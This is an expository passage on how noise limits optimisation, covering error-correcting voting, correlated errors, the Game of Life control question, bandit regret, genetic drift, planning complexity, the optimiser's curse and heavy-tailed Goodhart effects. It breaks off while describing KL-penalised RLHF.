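The nine-copy example assumed that the relays vote perfectly. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that reliable computation is possible even if the parts that correct errors sometimes fail too.

Take a voter with three inputs, each wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Without failures, its output is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, as in iterated 3-majority. Now suppose the voter also reverses its output with probability e. The output is wrong if the vote is wrong and the voter works, or if the vote is right and the voter fails. The new error is

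p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³).

If p = ½, then p′ = ½, so a signal that carries no information never regains any. What happens near that point depends on the slope of the error map,

dp′/dp = 6(1 − 2e)p(1 − p),

which equals 1.5(1 − 2e) at p = ½. If the slope is above 1, a signal slightly better than a coin flip improves with each round of voting. If it is below 1, each round makes the signal worse. The slope equals 1 when 1 − 2e = 2/3, so the threshold is e = 1/6.

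The following table shows where the error settles after many rounds when all the signals start out correct.

| How often a voter fails | Long-run error of each signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

With voters that fail 10% of the time, the error rate stays at 15% however many rounds there are, whereas the error rate of an uncorrected bit in a chain with the same failure rate rises towards 50%. If voters fail 20% of the time, signals that start out perfect are right only 58% of the time after ten rounds, and further voting makes them less accurate.

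The threshold rises to about 23% if voters take five inputs and fail no more often than before. But every design with a fixed number of inputs per part has some limit. A part that fails with probability e passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the bits that each input carries about an earlier signal. With three inputs, the total must shrink at each step if 3(1 − 2e)² is below 1, which happens when e exceeds about 0.21. William Evans and Leonard Schulman developed this argument into a general limit on noisy circuits in 1999. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller had already proved in 1991 that the threshold for three inputs is exactly 1/6 in circuits where each part sends its output to only one other part.

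If every voter needs three fresh, independent inputs, ten rounds of voting require 59,049 signals at the start. Von Neumann avoided this by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and shuffling the wires at random before each vote, which keeps the errors nearly independent without adding wires. A single output wire still fails at least as often as the last voter. But if 1,000 wires are each wrong 5.9% of the time, independently, the chance that most of them are wrong is negligible.

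### When copies share their errors

Suppose an optimiser averages n readings, each with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. Expanding the square gives n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms, so the variance of the mean is

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = σ²[r + (1 − r)/n].

If r is positive, the variance never falls below rσ², however large n is.

| Correlation between errors | Variance left with 10 readings | With 100 readings | With unlimited readings |
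|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the errors in a million readings have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the average of those readings is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. Similarly, if a shared fault makes every voter wrong at once 2% of the time, the majority is wrong at least 2% of the time, however many voters there are.

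An optimiser can try to become more reliable by running many copies of itself and having them vote. If the copies run on separate machines, random hardware faults are nearly independent, and the vote removes most of the errors they cause. But copies that all rely on the same false assumption make the same mistake, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

Using different designs helps, but less than one might expect. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson took 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Individual programs rarely failed, but several failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

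Correlation can also be useful if the optimiser can measure the shared error separately. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up outside noise with a microphone and subtract it from what the listener hears. If the noise at a second sensor has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in the main reading, subtracting the right multiple of it removes 81% of the noise variance. Averaging a million readings whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9 would remove only 10%.

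### Can a small region control a random grid?

The examples so far assume that relays and voters are already in place. An optimiser in an unprepared environment has to build them first, and random obstacles may destroy them before they work. In 2021, Alex Flint, an agent-foundations researcher, raised a question about this problem in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. These rules are enough to build a working computer out of cells.

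Flint's *control question* is whether a designer can make an entire Game of Life grid look like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps by choosing only the starting state of one corner region. The grid is 10³⁰ cells on each side, and the corner region is 10²⁰ cells on each side. The rest of the grid starts at random, and the designer can't see it when choosing. Life is deterministic, so the only randomness is in the starting state. An area that the designer's machinery has cleared therefore stays clear unless something enters it from outside.

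Flint refined the question after readers found starting states that make success impossible. For example, the random part might happen to contain a copy of the designed region, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner of an otherwise empty grid. The grid would then keep this rotational symmetry forever, so it could never form a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint's revised version requires success in at least 99% of random starting states.

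The target also has to be approximate, because some patterns can't arise from any earlier state. The Esolang wiki page *Game of Life* reports a 1971 example that fits in a 33 × 9 box. It also describes a 22 × 28 pattern, found by Salo and Törmä in 2022, that can appear only if it was already there one step earlier, so no machine inside the grid could construct it.

The number of bits also limits the choice of target. The designed region has 10⁴⁰ cells and therefore 2^(10⁴⁰) possible designs, while the grid has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states, so most final states are out of reach. Wentworth's theorem gives a similar limit, because any result that a design reliably produces must have a probability of at least about 2^(−10⁴⁰) when the corner region is random. But neither limit rules out a smiley face, since a simple picture takes very few bits to describe.

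#### Clearing the debris

The practical obstacle is what Life hobbyists call *ash*, the stable and repeating patterns left after a random area settles. Shintyakov (2008), in *Ash*, reported that about 2.8% of cells in ash are on, almost regardless of how many were on at the start. Rival machines are a smaller obstacle, because a random grid of 10⁶⁰ cells probably contains any given pattern of up to only about 199 cells, roughly a 14 × 14 square, which is much too small for a computer.

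A machine can examine a patch of ash only by sending something into it, such as a *glider*, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. The collision can set off a burst of activity that creates more ash and sends stray gliders back towards the machine. One sceptic concluded that clearing a large area is impossible, because probing a patch changes it before the machine can work out how to dismantle it.

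However, a cleaner may not need information about exactly what is in its way. Many different states of Life lead to the same next state, so the rules can destroy information about the starting state. Under Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, this means a blind policy could in principle remove a lot of entropy. Because ash is statistically similar everywhere, a fixed sequence of gliders that worked in one place should usually work elsewhere. This possibility also weakens Flint's conjecture that any pattern able to control a region much larger than itself must perceive, think and act in a recognisably AI-like way.

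Experiments with fixed sequences have had mixed results. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, a hobbyist reported firing single gliders into ash at regular intervals. With a glider every 200 or 1,000 steps, some runs cleared a narrow path as long as 10,000 cells. At 200 steps, each diagonal cell of progress took about 20 gliders on average. Gliders every 30 or 100 steps did not seem to work. The hobbyist tried to widen the path by switching between two adjacent lanes after every 1,000 gliders. This looked promising at first, but further tests in 2015 showed that it failed. The tests were informal and used no statistical analysis, so they are better evidence that narrow paths are possible than that any particular interval is best.

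Another experimenter responded to Flint's question by firing gliders slowly along 20 adjacent lanes. The collisions created more ash than they removed, and a column of debris grew back towards the source. Someone else had already tried much the same thing, with the same result.

More elaborate methods include a test of whether the cleaning has worked. Dave Greene, an experienced Life hobbyist, outlined one in January 2009 in reply to Shintyakov. The machine would sit behind a shield of small blocks and test nearby space one cell at a time, using a reaction that destroys common objects and returns an "all clear" signal if the cell is empty. If no signal came back, the machine would start again from the first cell. But Greene thought a reliable cleaner was "very unlikely to exist", partly because some objects absorb a test signal and remain unchanged.

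By October 2021, further experiments had made a workable "space-cleaning" mechanism look much more likely to Greene than it had a year earlier, though he wrote that the technology was not entirely proven. He thought the mechanism might be reliable enough for a very slow machine to draw the smiley face in more than 99% of cases.

In the summer of 2026, a post in *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, another forum thread, mentioned a hobbyist who was still looking for "ash-clearing" groups of spaceships (patterns that travel across the grid, as gliders do). The hobbyist had found a block that absorbs a pair of spaceships and survives. Blocks are among the most common objects in ash, so this kind of obstacle could stop a cleaner.

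#### How reliable a cleaner would have to be

How reliable the machine must be depends on whether it can recover from mistakes. Suppose it clears the grid in about 10²⁰ patches, each the size of the designed region. If a single failure ruined the whole picture, each patch's failure probability could be at most about 10⁻²² for the machine to succeed 99% of the time. If the machine could detect a failed patch and clear it again, it could tolerate a much higher failure rate.

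Self-copying machines could tolerate even more failures. As a participant in *Life inside the game of life* pointed out, if a cleaner copies itself into the space it clears, the number of copies grows on average as long as it fails less than half the time. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of producing a second machine and otherwise destroys the first. A population of one machine still has a two-in-three chance of eventually dying out. If it starts with 20 machines whose failures are independent, the chance is about 0.03%. But the machines must also stop copying themselves at the right places and leave a stable picture behind, which is harder than surviving.

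The control question remains open for Life. Nobody has demonstrated a machine that reliably clears a wide area of ash, copies itself into the cleared space and draws a picture there, and nobody has proved that one is impossible. A negative answer for Life would not carry over to every grid with simple local rules. Andrei Toom found a rule under which each cell takes the majority value of itself and two of its neighbours. On an infinite grid, this rule can preserve one bit for ever, even if random errors keep occurring in every cell, provided they are rare enough.

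## How many trials and how much computation noise costs

In the repeated two-box game, noise slowed learning but didn't lower the best performance the optimiser could eventually reach. The number of trials an optimiser needs to find the best option depends on how large the noise is and how close the options are in value.

### Telling two options apart

Suppose an old option is known to win 50% of the time, and a new one in fact wins 51% of the time. An optimiser tries the new option n times and calculates its share of wins. Deriving how many trials it needs to tell that the new option is better takes four steps.

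1. If each result has variance σ², the share of wins has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For odds close to even, σ is 0.5.
2. To keep false alarms to 5%, the optimiser declares a difference only if the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%.
3. To detect a true difference Δ 80% of the time, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations.
4. Setting Δ = 2.8σ/√n gives n ≈ 7.85σ²/Δ².

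For a difference of one percentage point, n is about 20,000. With 10,000 trials, the optimiser would miss the difference about half the time. Because the formula divides the variance by the square of the difference, detecting a difference of a tenth of a point takes 2 million trials. If the old option's win rate is also unknown, detecting a one-point difference takes about 39,000 trials of each option.

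Checking the results after every trial and stopping as soon as they are decisive reduces the average number of trials needed. With Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, the average falls to about 9,500 when the new option wins 51% of the time, if only false claims that it is *better* count towards the 5%. No procedure with the same error rates can have a lower average, because those error rates require about 1.9 nats of evidence and each trial provides an average of 0.0002 nats, the KL divergence between a 51% chance and a 50% chance.

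### What exploring costs

The number of trials needed to tell two options apart can exaggerate how much noise hurts an optimiser. An optimiser that can't tell a 51% chance of a prize from a 50% chance loses, on average, only one prize per hundred rounds by choosing the worse option. A better measure is *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always playing the best option. Statisticians study it in the *bandit problem*, where a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds.

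A small example gives a lower bound on regret for every algorithm. Option A wins 50% of the time, and option B is equally likely to win 50.5% or 49.5% of the time. The player has 10,000 rounds. Even if the player chose B in all of them, its expected total would be either 5,050 or 4,950 wins, with a standard deviation of 50, so the best guess about B would still be wrong about 16% of the time. The player therefore has at least a 16% chance of choosing the worse option in each round, and on average wins at least 0.16 × 0.005 × 10,000 ≈ 8 fewer prizes than if they had always chosen the better option.

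If the gap between the options shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of rounds n grows, the same argument gives a regret of at least about 0.08√n. Over 10,000 rounds, this minimum is eight prizes out of about 5,000, which is a small loss. For K options, the worst-case bound is of order √(Kn), so the loss per round is of order √(K/n). With K fixed, this tends to zero as n grows, so an algorithm can still approach the ceiling. But with 10,000 options and 10,000 rounds, √(Kn) equals the number of rounds, and no algorithm can guarantee coming close to the ceiling.

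These worst cases assume the most awkward gap for the length of the run. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a bound for fixed odds in 1985. It applies to any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of n, whatever the odds. (Without this condition, a player who always picks B would have no regret whenever B happens to be best.) Such an algorithm must, in the long run, play each inferior option at least about

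ln(n)/D(p‖p*)

times, where D is the KL divergence in nats between the inferior option's results and the best option's. With odds of 50% and 51%, each tenfold increase in the length of the run adds at least about 115 lost prizes. With odds of 50% and 60%, it adds about 11. Without noise, the player could try each option once and never lose anything again.

### Following a noisy slope

Many optimisers adjust a continuous setting by measuring which way is downhill. In the standard model, from Nemirovski and Yudin's work in the 1970s, an algorithm chooses a point and receives the height and slope of an unknown function there. In *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010) derived lower bounds for this model by showing that an algorithm good at finding the minimum must also be good at telling functions apart.

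Their simplest example is f(x) = ½(x − θ)², where θ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. With exact answers, one query at 0 is enough, because the slope there is −θ. Suppose instead that the height and slope both have normally distributed errors with variance σ², and that the algorithm must get within ε of the minimum value with probability 1 − δ.

1. Take two such functions, with minima at ½ − √(2ε) and ½ + √(2ε). No point is within ε of the minimum for both.
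2. The algorithm's answer therefore identifies the function with probability at least 1 − δ, which requires at least ln 2 − h(δ) nats of information, where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ.
3. The slopes of the two functions differ by 2√(2ε) and their heights by at most √(2ε), so each noisy answer supplies at most 5ε/σ² nats.
4. The algorithm needs at least σ²[ln 2 − h(δ)]/(5ε) queries.

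With σ = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, noise raises the number of queries needed from one to at least 740. The bound's constant factor is loose, but its rate is right, since stochastic gradient descent (repeatedly taking a small step down the measured slope) achieves that rate. The rate is again variance over squared difference, and here the difference is in position. The function is so flat near its minimum that an error of ε in height corresponds to an error of about √ε in position.

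The same method gives bounds for wider classes of convex (bowl-shaped) functions. Here d is the number of dimensions, and the rates for the noisy case are given without their dependence on d.

| Function and answers | Queries needed, in order of magnitude | For an error ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Limited slope, exact answers | d log(1/ε) | A fixed number more |
| Curves at least as much as a fixed parabola, noisy answers | σ²/ε | 10 times as many |
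| Limited slope, noisy answers | σ²/ε² | 100 times as many |

Raginsky and Rakhlin call this a law of diminishing returns. As the algorithm approaches the minimum, the slope it measures shrinks, but the noise doesn't.

Noise adds far fewer trials if questions stay informative near the target. Suppose an optimiser looks for a threshold by asking "is it higher than x?", and each answer is right 90% of the time however close x is to the threshold. Each answer gives up to 0.53 bits of information, so finding the threshold to one part in a million takes roughly 40 well-chosen questions, compared with 20 if the answers are exact. The number of questions still grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. If the answers become less reliable as x approaches the threshold, this advantage disappears.

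A further cost arises if the optimiser receives only a short summary of each measurement. Kim (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization*, gives each step a budget of B bits to describe a noisy slope in d dimensions. For functions of the form ½‖x − θ‖², the number of steps must be at least of order

(σ²d/ε) × max{1, d/B},

where ε is again the allowed error in the function's value. The slope at x is x − θ plus noise, so whoever writes the summary can subtract x, and what remains is a noisy reading of θ that doesn't depend on x. A clever choice of x therefore gains nothing, and the task becomes one of estimating an average from compressed readings.

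Below about one bit per dimension, making each summary ten times shorter raises the minimum number of steps tenfold, so the total number of bits doesn't fall. Kim was motivated by the training of language models with slopes rounded to four or eight bits per number. That is more than one bit per dimension, so the bound is of the same order as with unlimited precision. Kim makes no claim about such training beyond this baseline. The preprint also gives a method that nearly matches the lower bound, but the method assumes slopes of limited size, while the bound uses normally distributed noise, which has no such limit.

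### Which of these costs an optimiser can avoid

All these bounds assume a fixed amount of ignorance and a fixed kind of trial, and an optimiser can sometimes change both.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of trials an optimiser needs. If its uncertainty about an option's win rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, its knowledge is equivalent to about 100 trials, and at half a point it is equivalent to about 10,000. Knowing how options resemble one another saves even more trials. Someone who knows that a thousand recipes differ in only five ingredients, each with a separate effect, can learn about all of them from each meal. The saving depends on the knowledge being correct, since a confident mistake takes many trials to undo.

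Better experiments need fewer trials because they reduce the variance or enlarge the difference. A farmer who compares two seeds on the same fields removes the variation between fields. If results on the same field have a correlation of 0.9, the farmer needs about 3,900 trials of each option instead of 39,000. Where effects are proportional to the dose, multiplying the dose by ten reduces the number of trials needed to a hundredth.

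Running trials in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. A company with millions of customers can run 20,000 trials in an hour, but a government can try only one constitution at a time. Parallel trials also can't build on one another's results, and if they share errors, they provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

Simulation replaces trials with computation, but running a simulator more often doesn't correct its errors. If its estimate of the difference between two options is off by two percentage points, a billion simulated trials can make an optimiser certain that the 50% option beats the 51% option. Engineers can simulate a bridge well because they know the mechanics, which is another form of prior knowledge.

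### Natural selection against random drift

Biologists can measure how noise weakens selection in evolution. In a finite population, chance partly determines which individuals leave offspring, so the frequencies of gene variants change randomly from generation to generation. This *genetic drift* can eliminate a useful mutation or *fix* a harmful one, meaning that it spreads to the whole population.

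Motoo Kimura derived the probability of fixation in 1962. For a new mutation in a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, where each copy of the mutation adds s to fitness, it is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−4Ns)).

A neutral mutation (s = 0) reaches fixation with probability 1/(2N). The table shows how often other mutations reach fixation compared with a neutral one.

| Population | Advantage of 0.001 | Disadvantage of 0.001 |
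|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 times | 0.8 times |
| 1,000 | 4 times | 0.07 times |
| 10,000 | 40 times | Practically never |

Selection hardly distinguishes the two mutations in the population of 100, but it distinguishes them almost perfectly in the population of 10,000. Even in the larger population, drift eliminates the helpful mutation 99.8% of the time. Population size acts much like the number of trials in a test, and selection becomes effective once 4Ns is well above 1.

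#### Mutation rates and the drift barrier

Drift may prevent selection from perfecting the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour accurate copying of DNA. But each improvement in accuracy prevents fewer mutations than the one before. Lynch (2012), in *The Population-genetic Environment*, argues that selection can't lower the rate further once the advantage of doing so falls below 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. This *drift-barrier hypothesis* predicts higher mutation rates in species with smaller populations.

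Comparisons between species broadly agree. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) reported that mutation rates are lower in species with larger effective populations and in species with more coding DNA, which gives harmful mutations a larger target. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) found the same relation with population size for inserted and deleted stretches of DNA in 14 species. *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* (Lynch, Ali and colleagues) reported that the relation with population size also holds within every major group of organisms. The human rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per site per generation, about 1,600 times the rate in *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism, according to figures collected in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*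 (Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues).

Laboratory evolution experiments suggest that chemical limits don't set mutation rates. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that mutation rates in experimental populations quickly rose or fell when conditions changed. Some populations that had lost one of their DNA repair systems evolved lower rates by other means.

However, drift doesn't seem to explain why mutation rates are as high as they are. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimated the drift barrier for a range of species and found observed rates well above it in every one. The rate was over 3,000 times the barrier in yeast and about 130 times in fruit flies. The estimates depend on uncertain parameters, but errors that large would be surprising. If the estimates are roughly right, selection could still lower the rates, and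 something else must be keeping them high, such as the extra time or energy that more accurate copying takes.

The comparisons between species have weaknesses too. Lafond and colleagues call the drift barrier the dominant theory but say that it leaves much of the variation unexplained, and that other differences between species may produce part of the pattern. de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, accept that the theory fits the contrast between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but find the fit less clear within vertebrates. Across animals, mutation rates per generation mostly lie within a factor of ten, although generation times differ a thousandfold. This may be because animals with small populations tend to live longer, so a gene variant that adds mutations every year does more damage per generation. Selection against the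 variant would then be stronger, offsetting the stronger drift. The correlation with population size is good evidence that noise weakens selection, but it remains unproven that the drift barrier explains where mutation rates settle.

#### How fast selection can accumulate information

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit on how much information selection can accumulate in each generation. They measure accumulated information as the KL divergence between the distribution of possible populations with selection and the distribution without it. The proof resembles Wentworth's argument about chains, except that selection acts again at every link.

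1. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the information can grow in one generation by at most the divergence that selection adds in that generation, given the current population.
2. In the model, reproduction means drawing parents at random. Without selection, a parent has a genotype of frequency x with probability x. With selection, the probability is xw, where w is the genotype's fitness relative to the population average.
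3. Each draw adds a divergence of C = Σ xw log₂ w, which Hledík and colleagues call the *cost of selection*.
4. With N individuals there are kN independent draws, so the gain is at most kN times the average of C. For asexual reproduction k is 1, and if selection acts on both parents it is 2.

If half of an asexual population of 10,000 has a relative fitness of 1.01 and the other half 0.99, C is 0.00007 bits and the population can gain at most 0.72 bits in that generation. Earlier calculations that ignored drift gave a limit of C, 10,000 times lower.

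The higher limit is attainable only when selection is weak. Fixing a single new mutation with certainty would require allowing only its carrier to reproduce. The cost of selection and the gain would then both be log₂ N bits, so the factor of N disappears. Most of the cost of strong selection goes into making a mutation spread faster, which adds no lasting information because that depends only on whether the mutation becomes fixed.

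Selection that is too weak to control any one gene can still control a trait that depends on many genes. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites in the genome, where the favoured version of each site raised fitness by 1%. Population size times this advantage (Ns) was only 0.4, so drift strongly influenced every site. Each site held less than a tenth of a bit of information, but together they held 88 bits. The information per site implies that the average individual had the favoured version at about 670 sites, compared with 500 expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 16. Variation in fitness was only 0.0017. Drift can therefore obscure the effect of selection at each site without obscuring the total effect, provided that recombination lets selection act on the sites almost independently. Similar simulations without recombination maintained less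 information for the same variation in fitness.

The theorem assumes a population of constant size and compares it with a neutral population that has the same mutation and recombination. It limits how quickly information can accumulate, but Hledík and colleagues have no equally general limit on how much information selection can maintain against mutation. In their example of 10,000 sexually reproducing individuals and a cost of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, which would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some later reversed.

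### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

An optimiser that has learned every probability still has to work out what to do. If it can see the current state before each action, noise makes this only moderately harder. The method is to start at the last step and work backwards, using

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V′(s′)],

where V(s) is the best expected total from state s onwards, r is the immediate reward, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and V′ is the value already calculated for the following step. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

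The work is polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be enormous. A machine with 100 switches has about 10³⁰ states, which is too many to list, with or without noise. Noise adds another difficulty. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning with known states can be done very quickly in parallel if each action has only one possible result, but probably can't be if results are random. An optimiser with a million processors may therefore gain less from them in a noisy world.

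Planning becomes much harder when the optimiser can't see the state, because the best action then depends on everything it has observed so far. With two possible observations at each step, a ten-step plan must cover 1,023 different histories, and with two actions there are 2¹⁰²³ such plans. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan over a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Nearly all computer scientists believe that such problems can take exponential time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that unlimited preparation probably wouldn't help, because in general no compact, fast rule can carry out the best policy. With no observations, the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier, since a plan is then just a list of actions.

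Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, no program can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Deadlines and discounting make the problem easier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 90% of the one before, everything after the first 88 steps adds less than 0.001 to the total. An optimiser can therefore get within 0.001 of the best result by planning for only those 88 steps, though that problem may still be very large.

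These are worst-case results, so they don't tell us much about how well an optimiser will do on a typical problem. To prove them, mathematicians construct planning problems that encode difficult logical puzzles or the workings of an arbitrary computer. The proofs show that no efficient method solves *every* problem exactly. A method can still solve most of the problems that arise in practice, or come within 1% of the best result on all of them. But typical cases can also be hard. For example, a good cipher is hard to break for almost every key.

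Steering a vehicle with noisy instruments shows how large the difference can be. The problem has infinitely many states, all hidden, but engineers have had an exact solution since the 1960s for cases where the motion is linear, the errors are normally distributed and the penalty is the square of the deviation. The controller keeps a running estimate of the state and multiplies it by fixed numbers, which takes a cheap chip a fraction of a millisecond.

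The bandit problem is partly observed too, because the true odds of each machine are hidden. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that when the machines are independent and future prizes are discounted at a constant rate, the best policy is to calculate one number for each machine from its own record and play the machine with the highest number. Adding a machine then adds only one more calculation, even though it multiplies the number of possible plans.

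## What stronger optimisation gains when scores or outcomes are uncertain

An optimiser often can't measure an option's true value, V, so it selects on a proxy score, such as an exam mark or a profit forecast. The score is U = V + X, where X is the error. This error can change which option the optimiser picks.

Optimisation pressure is how hard an optimiser selects among its options, and it is separate from the size of the optimiser's goal. A company that interviews ten applicants and hires the best applies bounded pressure, and so does a company that makes only small changes to its usual practice. Pressure is unbounded if the optimiser picks the highest-scoring of all possible options. A *bounded goal* is one that an optimiser can achieve completely, such as filling a single vacancy. Such a goal doesn't limit the pressure, because a company could search the whole world to fill one vacancy.

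### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it is general.

1. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option.
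2. The estimate of the truly best option equals its true value on average.
3. That true value is at least as high as the true value of the chosen option.

The chosen option's estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value. The overestimate grows with the number of options and shrinks as their true values differ more. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that it is about two standard deviations with 30 equally good options. The following figures, for three options a fixed distance apart, come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of an error in their simulation.

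| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one the optimiser picks. The curse mainly distorts what the optimiser expects from its choice, but it causes a loss if the optimiser could also do nothing. For example, if three projects are all worthless and doing one costs 0.5, the best-looking project will usually seem worth doing, and the optimiser will lose 0.5 by choosing it.

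Companies that test many product changes on their customers tend to overestimate a change's effect when they use the same experiment to choose the change and to estimate its effect. Mudd and colleagues (2025) found that this bias grows with the sampling noise and the selection threshold, and is smaller when the true effect is larger.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior distribution, which describes how good such options usually are. If true values and errors are both normal with mean zero, the best estimate of the true value is

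E[V|U] = U × var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)).

If the prior is right, the true value of the chosen option matches its corrected estimate on average. The correction can also change which option is chosen. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Option A scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 2, and option B scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected estimates are 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

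### Choosing the best of n when errors are normal

Suppose an optimiser draws n options from a default distribution and takes the one with the highest score. The options' true values and the errors in their scores are independent, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest score averages 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.58.
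3. Value and error contribute equally to the score on average, so the expected true value is half of this, or 2.29.

With a million options, the top-scoring one has an average score of 6.88, twice its average true value of 3.44, but the optimiser still gains from the additional options. An optimiser with exact scores would average 3.24 from the best of 1,000 options, while one with noisy scores would need about 250,000 to match that. Normally distributed errors therefore greatly increase the number of options needed to reach a given true value, but the selected option's average true value still rises without limit as options are added.

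### Light and heavy tails

This encouraging result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose one option in 10,000 also has a scoring glitch that adds at least 1,000 points. The glitches are unrelated to true value, and their sizes follow a *power law*, meaning that the chance of a glitch larger than x is proportional to a fixed negative power of x. An optimiser that picks the highest score always picks a glitched option if there is one.

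| Options | True value with normal errors | True value with occasional glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

Extra optimisation pressure improves the result up to about 1,000 options. Beyond that, it mostly makes a glitch more likely, and the true value falls back to the default average of zero.

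Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general results of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞,

so that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

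One of their theorems concerns an optimiser that accepts a random option from those scoring above a threshold t. It makes four assumptions:

- The true value V and the error X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, a single large error is almost always responsible. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
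- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p above 1.

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] tends to E[V] as the threshold t rises, so selecting with a very high threshold gives about the same average V as picking at random.

An option worth 3 needs a smaller error to reach the threshold than an option worth 0, so it is more likely to pass. How much more likely depends on the tail of the error distribution.

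| Distribution of the error | Advantage at a threshold of 10 | Advantage at higher thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | About 170 billion times as likely | Grows without limit |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 20 times as likely | Stays at 20 times |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x² | Twice as likely | Shrinks towards no advantage |

A high threshold t hardly distinguishes good options from bad ones when the error X follows a power law, but distinguishes them ever more strongly when X is normal. A second theorem covers the normal case. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows and the true value V has no upper bound, the expected true value rises without limit. An exponential error is light-tailed but doesn't meet this condition, because the ratio stays at 1/e. With an exponential error and a standard normal V, the expected true value levels off at 1.

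An optimiser that knows the distribution of the errors can avoid the worst of these losses. In the glitch example, it could reject every option that scores near or above 1,000 and choose the best of the rest, which would recover almost all of the loss. But this correction depends on knowing how common extreme errors are, and the optimiser has the least data about those errors.

### Staying near a default policy

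Another way to bound the pressure is to penalise departures from a default policy. AI companies do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate a language model's answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original language model discourages large changes. The training therefore aims to maximise

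E[U] − β × (KL divergence from the default),

where a smaller β allows more pressure.

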